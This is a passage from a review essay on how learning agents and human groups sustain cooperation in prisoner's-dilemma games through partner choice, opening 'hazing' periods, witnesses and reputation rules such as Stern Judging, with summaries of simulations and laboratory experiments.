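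For Out-for-Tat to raise cooperation, the agents must also differ enough at the start. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) finds this for agents that follow a fixed partner rule and learn only how often to cooperate. Populations that always stay and populations that always leave both end in universal defection.

Suppose every agent cooperates half the time. A partner that has just cooperated is no more likely to cooperate next time than a stranger, so an agent gains nothing by keeping it. Now suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The average is the same, but a partner that has just cooperated has an 82% chance of doing so again, compared with 50% for a stranger. For episodes of two rounds, Russell and colleagues show that cooperation grows if the variance of these probabilities,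 multiplied by the benefit a cooperator gives its partner, is more than twice the payoff the cooperator gives up. Early on, Leung and Turrini's agents also differed somewhat in how often they cooperated. By episode 100, a few agents in one run had formed stable pairs and were earning 60 per episode, the most that mutual cooperation can yield.

### Loyalty to defectors

Always staying with a partner helps cooperators who have found each other, but it also keeps cooperators with defectors. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, studied this in a network of 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each. Each agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected against all of them. From time to time, two linked agents saw each other's strategy and chose whether to keep the link. If either cut it, one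 of the two got a random new neighbour.

The agents used Q-learning to learn which partners to leave, but they copied their game strategy from neighbours with higher total payoffs. The study is therefore better evidence about learning whom to leave than about selfish agents learning to cooperate. In the hardest version of the game, the payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Even then, nearly all agents ended up cooperating if they could revise their links often enough relative to how often they copied strategies, but defection prevailed when they revised links too rarely.

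The agents learned only two partner rules in this game: Out-for-Tat and "loyalty", the researchers' name for always staying. Almost all agents used Out-for-Tat where cooperation had prevailed, but a substantial share were loyal where defection had. The researchers argue that this is because leaving a defector does little good if the replacement will probably defect too.

If 5% of the population cooperates, a defector linked to another defector gets 0 by staying. If it leaves, it has an even chance of a new link, and one time in twenty that link is to a cooperator and worth 2, so it gets 0.05 on average. A cooperator linked to a defector gets −1 by staying and about −0.45 by leaving. Cooperators therefore still have a clear reason to leave, and much of the loyalty in a defecting population may be little more than defectors' indifference between staying and leaving.

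Loyalty can still hold cooperation back. A cooperator that stays linked to a defector keeps supplying it with income, and the defector's high payoff leads its neighbours to copy it. But the timing suggests that loyalty was partly a result of cooperation failing. More than 90% of agents adopted Out-for-Tat early in the runs, including those where cooperation later collapsed, and some turned to loyalty only afterwards. Leung and colleagues conclude that partner rules and cooperation develop together and that neither alone causes the other.

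They also found that ostracism can go too far. When they imposed Out-for-Tat and let agents revise links very quickly, cooperation fell again. Agents had cut their links to defectors, which left some defectors in isolated pairs. The rules did not let an agent drop its only neighbour, and these agents had nobody else to copy, so they kept defecting against each other.

In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed 900 agents on a grid where two neighbours played only if both chose to. Cooperators learned to play mostly with other cooperators, and remembering more rounds helped them, whereas longer records had slowed cooperation in Son and colleagues' experiments. But with mutual cooperation worth 1, the share of cooperators fell from 99% to 29% as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose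 from 1.20 to 1.26. Training also gave each agent the population's average payoff for the action it had not taken, information that separate owners might not want to share.

### Meeting strangers without a record

Leaving a defector punishes it much less if its next partner knows nothing about it. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, warn of serial defectors, who cheat one partner and move on to the next. They consider the danger greater with AI agents such as trading bots, which may hide their identity more easily than people do.

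*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) again used 20 agents and payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, but without the record, so new partners saw nothing of each other's past. After each game they could stay or leave. An agent could learn one strategy for its first game with a partner and another for later games, when it could respond to what that partner had just done. Agents that met again after separating treated each other as new partners.

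The population went through five phases:

| Episodes | With a new partner | With a partner they have already played |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, then to stay, or to stay only if the partner also defected | Behaviour is mixed, with some shift towards defection |
| 100–10,000 | Little change | Defection spreads; agents leave defectors or leave everyone |
| 10,000–100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the main partner rule |
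| 100,000–1 million | Little change | Unconditional cooperation and Tit-for-Tat overtake defection |
| After 1 million | Most defect and stay | Most cooperate unconditionally or play Tit-for-Tat, and either follow Out-for-Tat or always stay |

Agents learn to defect against strangers almost at once, because a stranger's action gives them nothing to respond to. An agent that leaves its partner will therefore probably meet another defector, so agents learn to stay. Some also learn the reverse of Out-for-Tat for first meetings, exploiting a partner that cooperates and then leaving before it can retaliate.

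When partners stay together, their later games can differ from their first. Cooperation reached 75% by episode 5 million and stayed near that level, while a control with random matching quickly ended in defection. The population took far longer than Leung and Turrini's, although the two studies also used slightly different learning rules. About a quarter of the agents were still changing partners each round. New pairs usually start by defecting, so this turnover could explain most of the remaining defection.

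Tit-for-Tat cannot produce this outcome by itself. Two strict Tit-for-Tat players that defect at their first meeting will copy each other's defection in every later game. One player has to cooperate after its partner defects, and in this population the unconditional cooperators do so. When two of them are paired, they both cooperate from their second game onwards. If one meets a Tit-for-Tat player, it gets 0 in the second game while its partner gets 5, and they reach mutual cooperation in the third if the cooperator has not left. Out-for-Tat helps by breaking up pairs that remain stuck. As in the 2020 population, the pattern depends on the most forgiving agents accepting a loss, though here the loss comes from starting cooperation rather than from being easy to exploit.

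### How early defection deters exploit-and-leave

When players can leave and new partners know nothing about them, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round. If everyone cooperated with strangers, an agent could exploit a new partner every round and earn 5 each time, while an agent who stays and cooperates earns 3. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument.

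Suppose instead that partners expect each other to defect for a fixed number of games before they cooperate. An exploiter has to repeat this opening with each new victim. The table compares total payoffs over 20 rounds, assuming an exploiter always finds a partner that follows the plan.

| Opening defections | Stays and cooperates | Exploits and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 |
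| 2 | 56 | 44 |

With one opening defection, the exploiter earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. It gains 2 from each betrayal (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next opening (1 instead of 3). It still earns slightly more than it would by cooperating, because each gain comes before the loss and no opening follows its last betrayal. With two opening defections, it still gains 2 from each betrayal but loses 4 in the next opening, so it does better by staying with one partner and cooperating.

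Game theorists call this opening a hazing period. Berker and Conitzer prove the general condition for patient players, which is that a player must lose more by repeating the opening than it gains by cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the number of opening defections multiplied by R − P must be greater than T − R. With Anastassacos and colleagues' payoffs, where exploiting a partner yielded only 4, one defection would have been enough. With a payoff of 5, two are necessary, and an agent must also value the next round at more than about 62% of the present one.

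Yet Russell and colleagues' agents had only one separate stage for new partners and still learned to cooperate. The calculation assumes that a deserter always finds a new partner who cooperates in the second game, but many partners in the learned population do not. Some always defect, and Tit-for-Tat players defect in the second game because the deserter defected in the first. If a share p of new partners defect in the second game, exploiting and leaving earns 6 − 4p over two rounds, against 6 for staying with a known cooperator, so staying earns more even when p is small. The variety of strategies in the pool therefore partly replaces the longer opening that would otherwise be needed to deter desertion.

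Russell and colleagues then added a third stage, so agents could learn separate behaviour for the first game, the second, and all later ones. Most agents defected in the first two games and cooperated from the third. This opening matches the theory, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60% of games after 10 million episodes. The researchers suggest that more varied strategies and frequent switching made it harder for agents to tell lasting partnerships from exploitable ones. Each change of partner also meant two games without cooperation instead of one.

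A population can also settle on more hazing than it needs. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies an idealised population in which players commit to a sequence of actions and start again whenever their actions differ. Sequences become more common when they earn more than average. The best stable sequence has the shortest hazing period that works, but most starting mixtures lead to other sequences, and the sequences reached from the most starting mixtures have longer hazing periods. A player that waits longer before cooperating exploits those that begin sooner, so early cooperators have trouble getting established while defection is still common.

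The option to leave can nevertheless increase cooperation. Graser and colleagues simulated the evolution of a wide range of strategies and found 42% more cooperation on average when players could leave, although this figure depends on the range of payoffs they chose. One reason is that the option to leave gives a population a new way to escape universal defection. A strategy that defects, stays, and then cooperates only if its partner also stayed can spread in a population where everyone else defects and leaves. Staying marks a player as a possible cooperator, even though both players have just defected.

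### A norm for insiders and its cost to newcomers

Cooperation between established partners meets the conditions we set out earlier for a norm, for much the same reasons as in the 2020 population. An agent that defects faces retaliation or loses its partner, and would have avoided both by cooperating.

Defection against strangers is closer to a habit than a norm because, as with universal defection, the loss from cooperating is not a sanction. The one exception is a population where many agents follow the reverse of Out-for-Tat after a first meeting. These agents penalise cooperation with strangers, since they leave a partner because it cooperated and so send it back to face another stranger. The habit also supports the norm of leaving defectors, because a defector would lose less when its partner left if strangers cooperated.

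Opening a partnership with defection lowers the earnings of anyone who needs a new partner. If pairs open with one defection and last four rounds on average, each member earns 2.5 a round instead of 3. With two opening defections, each earns 2. Pairs that last 20 rounds lose only 0.1 or 0.2 a round. An agent whose partners keep leaving takes the larger loss repeatedly, even if it didn't cause the breakups, because nobody in the pool can distinguish it from a deserter. Where the players' payoffs differ, the losses may also be unequal, because each player may need a different amount of hazing, as Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) note in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*.

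Whether this meets the weak claim, that selfish agents can learn not to hinder others severely, depends on how the newcomer behaves at first. A newcomer that starts by defecting gets 1, as much as it would get if everyone always defected, but one that expects strangers to cooperate gets 0 until it learns otherwise, and may meet several agents that exploit it and leave.

A designer could reduce these losses without publishing everyone's behaviour. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* analyses a rule that lets players who have reached the cooperative stage give their partner a letter. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but having one shortens the period before cooperation begins with the next partner. A plausible reason is that a player who always leaves before the cooperative stage never receives a letter.

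Smaller trial exchanges would also help. In one of Berker and Conitzer's examples, each partner gets 4 from mutual defection, 5 from modest cooperation and 8 from full cooperation, and a player who cheats a full cooperator gains an extra 6. Without the modest option, new partners need two rounds of defection first, and each loses 8 in total compared with full cooperation. With it, they need only one round of defection and one of modest cooperation, and each loses 7. Finer steps could reduce the loss further, but it must always exceed 6, or players would gain by cheating and starting again with a new partner.

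## Witnesses and reputations: what agents must know about each other

Agents in the 2020 experiment could see every other agent's last action. Most real agents know far less about strangers, and someone has to compile and publish such a record. Leung and colleagues, whose 30-agent experiment was the source of the episode numbers for the four phases of learning, looked for the least information selfish agents need to cooperate. They kept the payoffs and the rule for picking partners the same and varied what the agents knew about one another.

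### One witness to each game

They compared three arrangements. The global model is the public record used in 2020. In the local model, an agent remembers only the last action each other agent took against it, and uses this memory to pick partners and to decide how to play. The observer model adds a witness to the local one. For every game, the program randomly picks a third agent to see and remember what both players did.

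In the local model, where agents relied only on direct experience, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. This rose to just over 40% when the chosen player, as well as the one that chose it, learned from the game whom to choose in future. The observer model also lets both players learn this way, and with one witness per game, mutual cooperation passed 90%. When agents could consult the full public record with a probability of only 0.3 and otherwise relied on their own memory, about 85% of games still ended in mutual cooperation.

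A single witness per game adds little information. The average agent plays two games a round, and in a population of 30, any particular outsider has a 1 in 28 chance of witnessing each one. An agent therefore sees a given other agent play a third party about once every 14 rounds. With 50 agents, the interval grows to about 24 rounds, and mutual cooperation fell to around 85%. A second witness shortens the interval to about 12 rounds, and mutual cooperation returned to above 90%. Larger populations therefore seem to need designs that give agents more information.

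Leung and colleagues attribute the effect of witnesses to how agents choose partners. With witnesses, an agent picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 in the local model, where agents know only their own history. Agents in the local model tend to return to a familiar partner, and they suffer when that partner changes its strategy. They also crowd around the few agents known to be generous. Late in the local runs, when most agents always defected, about nine different agents picked each unconditional cooperator per episode, compared with about four with witnesses. With witnesses, Tit-for-Tat players also received many more invitations, because agents that had never played them could have seen them cooperate.

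Agents with witnesses chose from a wider range of partners throughout the runs, including the long early period before cooperation spread. This supports the researchers' explanation that a wide choice of partners leads to cooperation, although cooperation could also widen the choice by creating more partners worth choosing.

### Rules that turn actions into reputations

A witness remembers what an agent did but not why, so agents that retaliate lose standing, just as they did under the public record. Many papers study rules that avoid this by judging an action according to whom it was aimed at.

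The literature concerns indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps somebody is helped in turn by third parties who know its reputation. The agents usually meet at random, so they cannot avoid a defector, only refuse to cooperate with it. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the incentives within a game are the same as in the 2020 experiment.

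In the simplest version a reputation is either good or bad. After each game, a rule gives the player a new reputation that depends on what it did and on its partner's reputation. That makes four cases to decide. Writing 1 for good and 0 for bad turns each rule into a string of four digits, and there are 16 possible rules. Four of them come up repeatedly:

| Rule | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good | Code |
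|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | bad | bad | good | good | 0011 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good | 0001 |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | 1011 |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | 1001 |

Suppose agent A defects against B, who has a good reputation. All four rules mark A as bad. A then meets C, who has a good reputation and defects against A. Stern Judging considers this defection justified and keeps C marked as good, whereas Image Scoring would mark C as bad too. If C had cooperated with A, Stern Judging would have marked C as bad for helping a bad agent. Stern Judging therefore penalizes the second-order free riding that the 2020 design rewarded, because an agent that leaves punishment to others loses its good reputation. A can regain its own good reputation in the same game by cooperating with C, though it loses c and gets nothing in return.

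Agent A saved c by defecting against B, but in the next game it lost the benefit b that C would otherwise have given it. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if γb > c, where γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round. With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must be above one third, the same threshold as in the repeated game with a Tit-for-Tat player. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive a version for reputations that are not always visible. If a partner sees an agent's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good, the condition becomes γqb > c. They prove this for Q-learners under Image Scoring, assuming that agents always defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones.

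### When learners ignore a good rule

These conditions show that cooperation can last once agents are using reputations. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether Q-learners learn to use them. Ten agents played randomly matched games, and a central scorer applied the Stern Judging rule after each one. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, models in which agents imitate their more successful peers predicted about 70% cooperation, but the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labelled every agent bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, their cooperation reached only about 40%.

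Universal defection remains an equilibrium under Stern Judging, as it was with partner choice. Cooperation is worthwhile only if enough agents act on reputations. Suppose a share x of agents discriminates, cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones, while the rest always defect. A patient agent that defects against a good partner saves c, and loses b only if its next partner is a discriminator, so it should cooperate only if x is greater than c/b. If the benefit is five times the cost, more than one agent in five must discriminate. The population has a tipping point at this threshold, because beyond it each new discriminator makes discriminating more attractive to the others.

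Anastassacos and colleagues found this threshold in practice. They replaced some of the learners with agents that always discriminated, and when these fixed agents made up 20% of the population, the remaining learners shifted abruptly to cooperation. In a group of ten, that means two fixed agents, so a learner meets one of them in two games out of nine. With only one fixed agent, it would be one game out of nine, which is too few for cooperation to bring a higher reward than defection while the other learners still defect. Adding such agents counts as environment design because it doesn't change the learners' goals, and a platform operator could do it by running a few programs itself.

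The other remedy does change the agents' goals, by rewarding each one partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. On its own, this raised cooperation to at most 75%, because agents in some populations disagreed about what the labels meant, with some cooperating with partners marked good and others with partners marked bad. Stern Judging can sustain either reading if everyone uses the same one. With the extra reward, making 5% of the population fixed agents was enough to bring cooperation to 90%.

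### Reaching the tipping point

Larger populations can learn to cooperate without fixed agents. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports on 500 Q-learners that met at random and saw both their own and their partner's reputation. Stern Judging and Simple Standing led to widespread cooperation. Image Scoring, Shunning and a rule that marks everyone as bad all ended in mutual defection.

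Image Scoring and Shunning fail despite their informative labels because a discriminator that refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation itself. Bad reputations then spread, as they could among retaliators in the 2020 population. If one agent in ten always defects, the share of agents in good standing shrinks by about a tenth every round until, apart from errors, nobody is good and the discriminators have stopped cooperating. Stern Judging and Simple Standing excuse defection against a bad partner, so discriminators keep their good reputations however many defectors they meet.

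Stern Judging also needed fewer discriminators than Simple Standing to tip the population. The calculation above gives both rules the same threshold, so the difference must come from something it leaves out. Unconditional cooperation may explain it. Simple Standing lets an agent cooperate with everybody and keep a good reputation, and such agents provide defectors with income.

Whether a population reaches cooperation also depends on how its agents learn. Chiva Gil compared several versions of Q-learning under Stern Judging and found that noisier updates helped, as did updates whose size depended on how often an agent had tried an action in a given situation. Geng and colleagues' theory explains why noise helps. When cooperation and defection are both stable, random variation in agents' experience can move them from one to the other. Averaging over more games before each update reduces this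 variation, and quadrupling the number of games halves it. An owner who trains an agent on more data per update may therefore make it more likely to keep defecting.

If an agent can see its own reputation, it can learn that a good reputation is valuable and that cooperating leads to one. It cannot learn this way if it sees only its partner's reputation, because the next partner's reputation does not depend on what the agent has just done.

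Geng and colleagues also report that 100 learners moved from defection to discrimination under Image Scoring, the rule that failed with Chiva Gil's population. Their set-up made this much easier because the agents could not cooperate with bad partners and began training by treating good ones at random. A good reputation therefore brought help half the time from the first round. With b = 5 and reputations visible 90% of the time, it added an average of 2.25 to an agent's payoff in the next game, while keeping it meant giving up 1. Agents that begin by treating good and bad partners alike, as ordinary learners do, have no such incentive to keep a good reputation.

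*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses the credit assignment problem in reputation systems, where an action affects an agent's income only after somebody has judged it and later partners have responded to the judgement. The paper's learner builds private models of the other agents from public observations and uses them to calculate how changing its behaviour would alter its reputation and so its future income. Rewarded only with its own payoff, the learner earned 99% of what full cooperation would yield when placed in a population that already followed Stern Judging or Simple Standing. Several standard methods ended up treating every partner the same.

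The result suggests that a selfish agent can learn to fit into a society with a working reputation system, without access to anyone else's rewards or software. But the other agents in these tests did not learn, so the experiment does not show whether a population of such learners would start to cooperate if all of them were defecting.

Discrimination under Stern Judging is a norm by the test set out earlier, and a more coherent one than in the 2020 population, because agents no longer lose standing for enforcing it. Agents can still ignore the labels. They start to cooperate with good partners only when enough others do, and a defector loses help it would otherwise have received. However, the agents learned only to uphold a standard of good behaviour that the designer had written.

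### Cooperation that leaves out a minority

The designer of a reputation rule can build a bias into it. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a 90% majority and a 10% minority that differed only in their group label. A reputation rule could use one four-digit code to judge dealings within a group and another to judge dealings between groups, which makes 256 possible combinations. Agents could also consider the group label when deciding whether to cooperate. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

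Some of the biased rules support a stable society in which the majority cooperates only with its own members and the minority, a tenth of the population, always defects. If pairs form at random and nobody makes mistakes, 81% of encounters are between two majority members, so the cooperation rate is 81%. With b = 5 and c = 1, a majority member earns 3.6 on average out of a possible 4, and a minority member earns 0. Total payoff is high and the minority is no worse off than under universal defection, so by that measure the design benefits society as a whole. But the minority gets none of the benefit, and its fairness score is zero.

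If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still cooperate when the minority defects. In the analysis, unbiased rules reliably produced fair outcomes, but not always cooperative ones. Some biased rules supported widespread and fair cooperation because the agents' stable strategy was to ignore the group labels. A designer therefore cannot judge a rule's fairness just by reading it.

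Smit and Santos then replaced the equilibrium analysis with 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and five in the minority. To help the agents connect reputation with reward, the program counted any help an agent received as a reward for its last action as a donor. Several rules that the equilibrium analysis had predicted would support fair cooperation no longer did so consistently, even with a benefit ten times the cost. Stern Judging and its close variants came nearest to the predicted results, but with smaller benefits they too depended on how many agents began the run already discriminating by reputation and ignoring groups.

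### Reputations assigned by neighbours

So far a single scorer has applied the rule. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agents learned to do the scoring themselves. Each of 400 agents on a grid played with its four neighbours, then scored each one from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the scores it received. Nobody told the agents what should earn a high score, but they learned to give defectors less than 0.1 and cooperators around 0.75.

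Their full method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), also multiplies part of an agent's payoff by its reputation during training, so a disreputable agent learns as if it had earned less. That is a change to the agents' rewards, and an owner would have the usual reason to leave it out. The researchers therefore provide a useful comparison by also testing agents that could see reputations but whose payoffs were unaffected. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0, and the table gives the share of cooperative actions after training:

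| What agents had | Exploiting pays 1.1, being exploited −0.1 | Exploiting pays 1.3, being exploited −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past actions only | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations they could see | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations built into rewards (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough for agents to cooperate when the temptation to defect was small, but it didn't help when the temptation was larger. Even the successful case relied on some help from the designer, who gave the part of each agent that assigned scores its own training signal, including a penalty for disagreeing with others' scores. Some agreement helped, but cooperation in the hardest games was lowest when the penalty counted as much as the agents' own interests.

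### Does a central scorer bring back the authority?

Partner choice had an advantage over fines because it needed no authority to judge every encounter. The central scorer behind Stern Judging collects no fines, but it still has to observe, judge and keep every reputation up to date, because each verdict depends on the partner's reputation, which comes from earlier verdicts. Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, object that an imposed rule limits such models to settings where a central authority can constrain the agents.

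They also model what may happen without an imposed rule, when agents imitate successful peers and can adopt any of the 16 scoring rules along with any way of responding to reputations. In small populations, cooperation fell to 7% of its level under the best imposed rule, and in populations of more than 50 it fell to 3% of that level. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners learned to defect when a randomly chosen agent judged each game. Even when fixed agents made up half the population, cooperation among the learners rose only to 30%.

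Agreeing on the rule does not solve the problem if agents apply it privately. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, describe this failure under Stern Judging. Suppose occasional errors make observers' opinions drift apart until any two of them agree about a third agent only half the time. If A then refuses to help B, observers who think B is bad approve, and those who think B is good disapprove. Opinion is also split if A helps. Half the population thinks an agent is good whatever it does, so cooperating no longer earns a better reputation and defectors take over. Pires and Santos, in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, call the underlying difficulty the punishment dilemma, in which one agent considers a defection justified but another considers it unjustified and punishes it.

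Chiva Gil defends the central scorer on the grounds that it only broadcasts information. It doesn't control anyone's rewards, and agents use its labels only if doing so benefits them. This answers the worry about inspecting or altering other owners' software. But the scorer still has power, because in a population of discriminators an agent with a bad label loses b in every game until the label changes. Whoever runs the scorer could use that power to favour friends or extract payments.

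*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) addresses another part of the objection, that somebody must force agents to accept the scores. In its model, each individual can trust its own judgement or that of a small public panel. Trust in the panel can spread through imitation, because those who share its verdicts have fewer misunderstandings and earn more. Two members are usually enough. How strict the panel should be depends on the rule. Stern Judging and Simple Standing work best with a strict panel, which calls someone good only if both members think so. Image Scoring and Shunning, which fail with a single scorer, can support high cooperation with a tolerant panel, which needs only one favourable opinion. The second opinion stops one refusal to help a defector from setting off the chain of bad reputations.

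Somebody has to pay such a panel and keep it honest. Kessinger and Plotkin calculate that agents would accept a tax of up to the entire gain from cooperation, since without the panel they would earn nothing. An agent that dodges the tax gets a bad reputation if an audit catches it, and the other agents then punish it by refusing to help. For discriminators to keep paying, the chance of an audit must exceed the tax divided by that maximum. A tax at a quarter of the maximum therefore requires auditing more than a quarter of the population each round. Further audits deter panel members from selling good reputations. The model shows how a scorer could survive among selfish agents, but it adds auditors to do so and does not explain how the institution comes to exist.

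Leung and colleagues' witnesses avoid much of this. Nobody has to judge whether a defection was justified, and witnesses cannot mislead each other because each keeps what it saw to itself. Such crude information is enough because agents choose their partners. An agent that distrusts a defector can pick somebody else without adding a defection to its own record, whereas under random matching it can only protect itself by defecting, which others may wrongly judge unjustified. A central scorer is therefore most useful where agents cannot choose whom they meet, or where the population is too large for a few witnesses to keep track of everyone. Both designs still depend on agents keeping the same identity. Xu and colleagues list the shedding of bad reputations among the known weaknesses of real rating systems, and an agent that can return under a new name can shed its reputation under either design.

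## Human groups whose members can change partners

Anastassacos and colleagues took partner choice from research on people. Psychologists and economists had run experiments in which volunteers could drop partners and choose new ones, and biologists had modelled how such choices might affect the evolution of cooperation. This work shows which details of a rule for changing partners matter, but it starts from people who are used to cooperating.

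### How fast ties can change

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, recruited people online and put them in groups of about 20. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. At the start, the program linked one in five possible pairs, which gave each player about four neighbours. In each round, players chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. A cooperator lost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, while defecting did not change anyone's points. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

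In one condition the links never changed, and in another the program reshuffled the whole network every round. In the other two, the program picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and showed one member of each pair what the other had last done. That member could then break the link or, if there was none, create one. Cooperation declined in the fixed, reshuffled and 10% conditions but held steady in the 30% condition, where people tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators.

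The incentives at the two rates were very different. Suppose everyone else always cooperates, even with a defector, but rejects the defector at the first opportunity. A player who defects once, at the start, saves about 190 points, or 50 for each of 3.8 neighbours. Each of the 19 other players then has a 5% chance of deciding about their link with the defector at the slow rate, and a 15% chance at the fast rate, so the defector ends up with about one link fewer at the slow rate and three fewer at the fast rate. A link between two cooperators is worth 50 points a round to each, and players can expect four more rounds, so each missing link loses the defector up to 200 points. The total loss is at most 190 points at the slow rate, which only cancels the saving, and up to 570 at the fast rate.

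The saving from defection grows with the number of neighbours. With 12 neighbours it is 600 points, and even the fast rate no longer deters defection. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) found the same pattern in an earlier simulation. Its 1,000 individuals, half of them cooperators at the start, tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs and could redirect links away from defectors. With 30 neighbours on average and a benefit twice the cost, as in Rand and colleagues' game, cooperators took over only if individuals revised their links about four times as often as their strategies. With more neighbours, they had to revise links even faster.

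Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, doubted that people need to pass such a threshold, because Rand and colleagues had tried only two rates. In their own experiment, groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and each player started with five neighbours. Everyone could see every player's actions in up to five previous rounds. Depending on the game, players could make one, three or five changes to their links every one, three or six rounds. They chose whom to approach or drop, and a new link needed both players' consent, whereas in Rand and colleagues' design the program chose the pairs and nobody could refuse a new link.

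When players could change links every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game. In fixed networks it started lower and declined. One change every three rounds was generally enough to increase cooperation significantly, and each additional change added less. Changing links only once, after round six, had little effect. Wang and colleagues found no threshold, perhaps because people who choose their own partners benefit more from each change.

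Changing partners too often may also harm cooperation. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and found that cooperation was highest when ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even with defectors. Wang and colleagues saw no decline at high rates when they allowed 23 changes per player per round, but they tried that rate only with a second, harsher set of payoffs.

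### Why cooperators kept links with defectors

Wang and colleagues had expected cooperators to punish defectors by cutting them off, but only 10% of the changes were deletions. Cooperators even accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed to them when changes were possible every round. The researchers attributed this to the payoffs and altered two of them:

| Outcome for a player, per link | Original payoff | Harsher payoff |
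|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Exploits a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −1 | −5 |

With the original payoffs, dropping a defector saved a cooperator 1 point a round, while a new link with a cooperator brought 4. A player who could make only a few changes therefore gained more by adding links than by dropping them. Defectors gained from every link, including those with each other, so they had no reason to drop any. With the harsher payoffs, dropping a defector saved a cooperator 5 points a round, more than a new link would bring.

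The share of deletions rose to 22%, and in seven of nine trials more than 90% of players cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. Yet the new payoffs had made cooperation riskier, because a player facing a defector now lost 4 points by cooperating instead of defecting, up from 2.

The limited number of changes does not explain everything, though. In some of the original groups, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by round four, so players had almost no links left to add and could have cut off defectors without giving anything up. But when a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators mostly began to defect too, and cooperation collapsed.

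These results are relevant to a weakness of the 2020 simulation, where being picked never hurt an agent. A designer may be able to strengthen exclusion by making agents lose from bad encounters, but this also increases the harm to cooperators who are exploited before they can leave. Because Wang and colleagues changed two payoffs together, their experiment does not show whether the loss to cooperators or the loss to pairs of defectors mattered more.

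### Leaving when strangers have no record

Players in both experiments could change partners and also learned how others had behaved. Earlier work on changing networks had not separated these two influences, according to the abstract of an experiment with 2,675 people, reposted by MindBlog (2018).

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, came closer to isolating the option to leave. They had 264 students in Beijing play anonymously in pairs, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. In the first condition, pairs stayed together until the program separated them, with a probability of one in six after each round. In the second, either player could also leave. In the third, everyone got a new partner every round. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

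| Condition | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 51–60 | All 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners cannot leave | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Either partner can leave | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| New partner every round | 39% | 28% | 32% |

The option to leave produced more cooperation than constant reshuffling but less than partnerships nobody could leave. After a partner cooperated, students chose to stay 92% of the time, compared with 53% after a partner defected. Zhang and colleagues classified 85% of the students as following Out-for-Tat, loosely defined as leaving defectors significantly more often than cooperators.

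In the evolutionary simulations of Graser and colleagues, by contrast, the option to leave increased cooperation relative to pairs that could not choose to separate. Their analysis helps explain the difference. A player who stays and retaliates keeps the defector from exploiting anyone else, while a player who leaves sends the defector back to the pool to find another victim. Retaliation reduces defectors' income more when they are rare, but leaving reduces it more when they are common, because cooperators stay in their pairs and defectors mostly meet each other.

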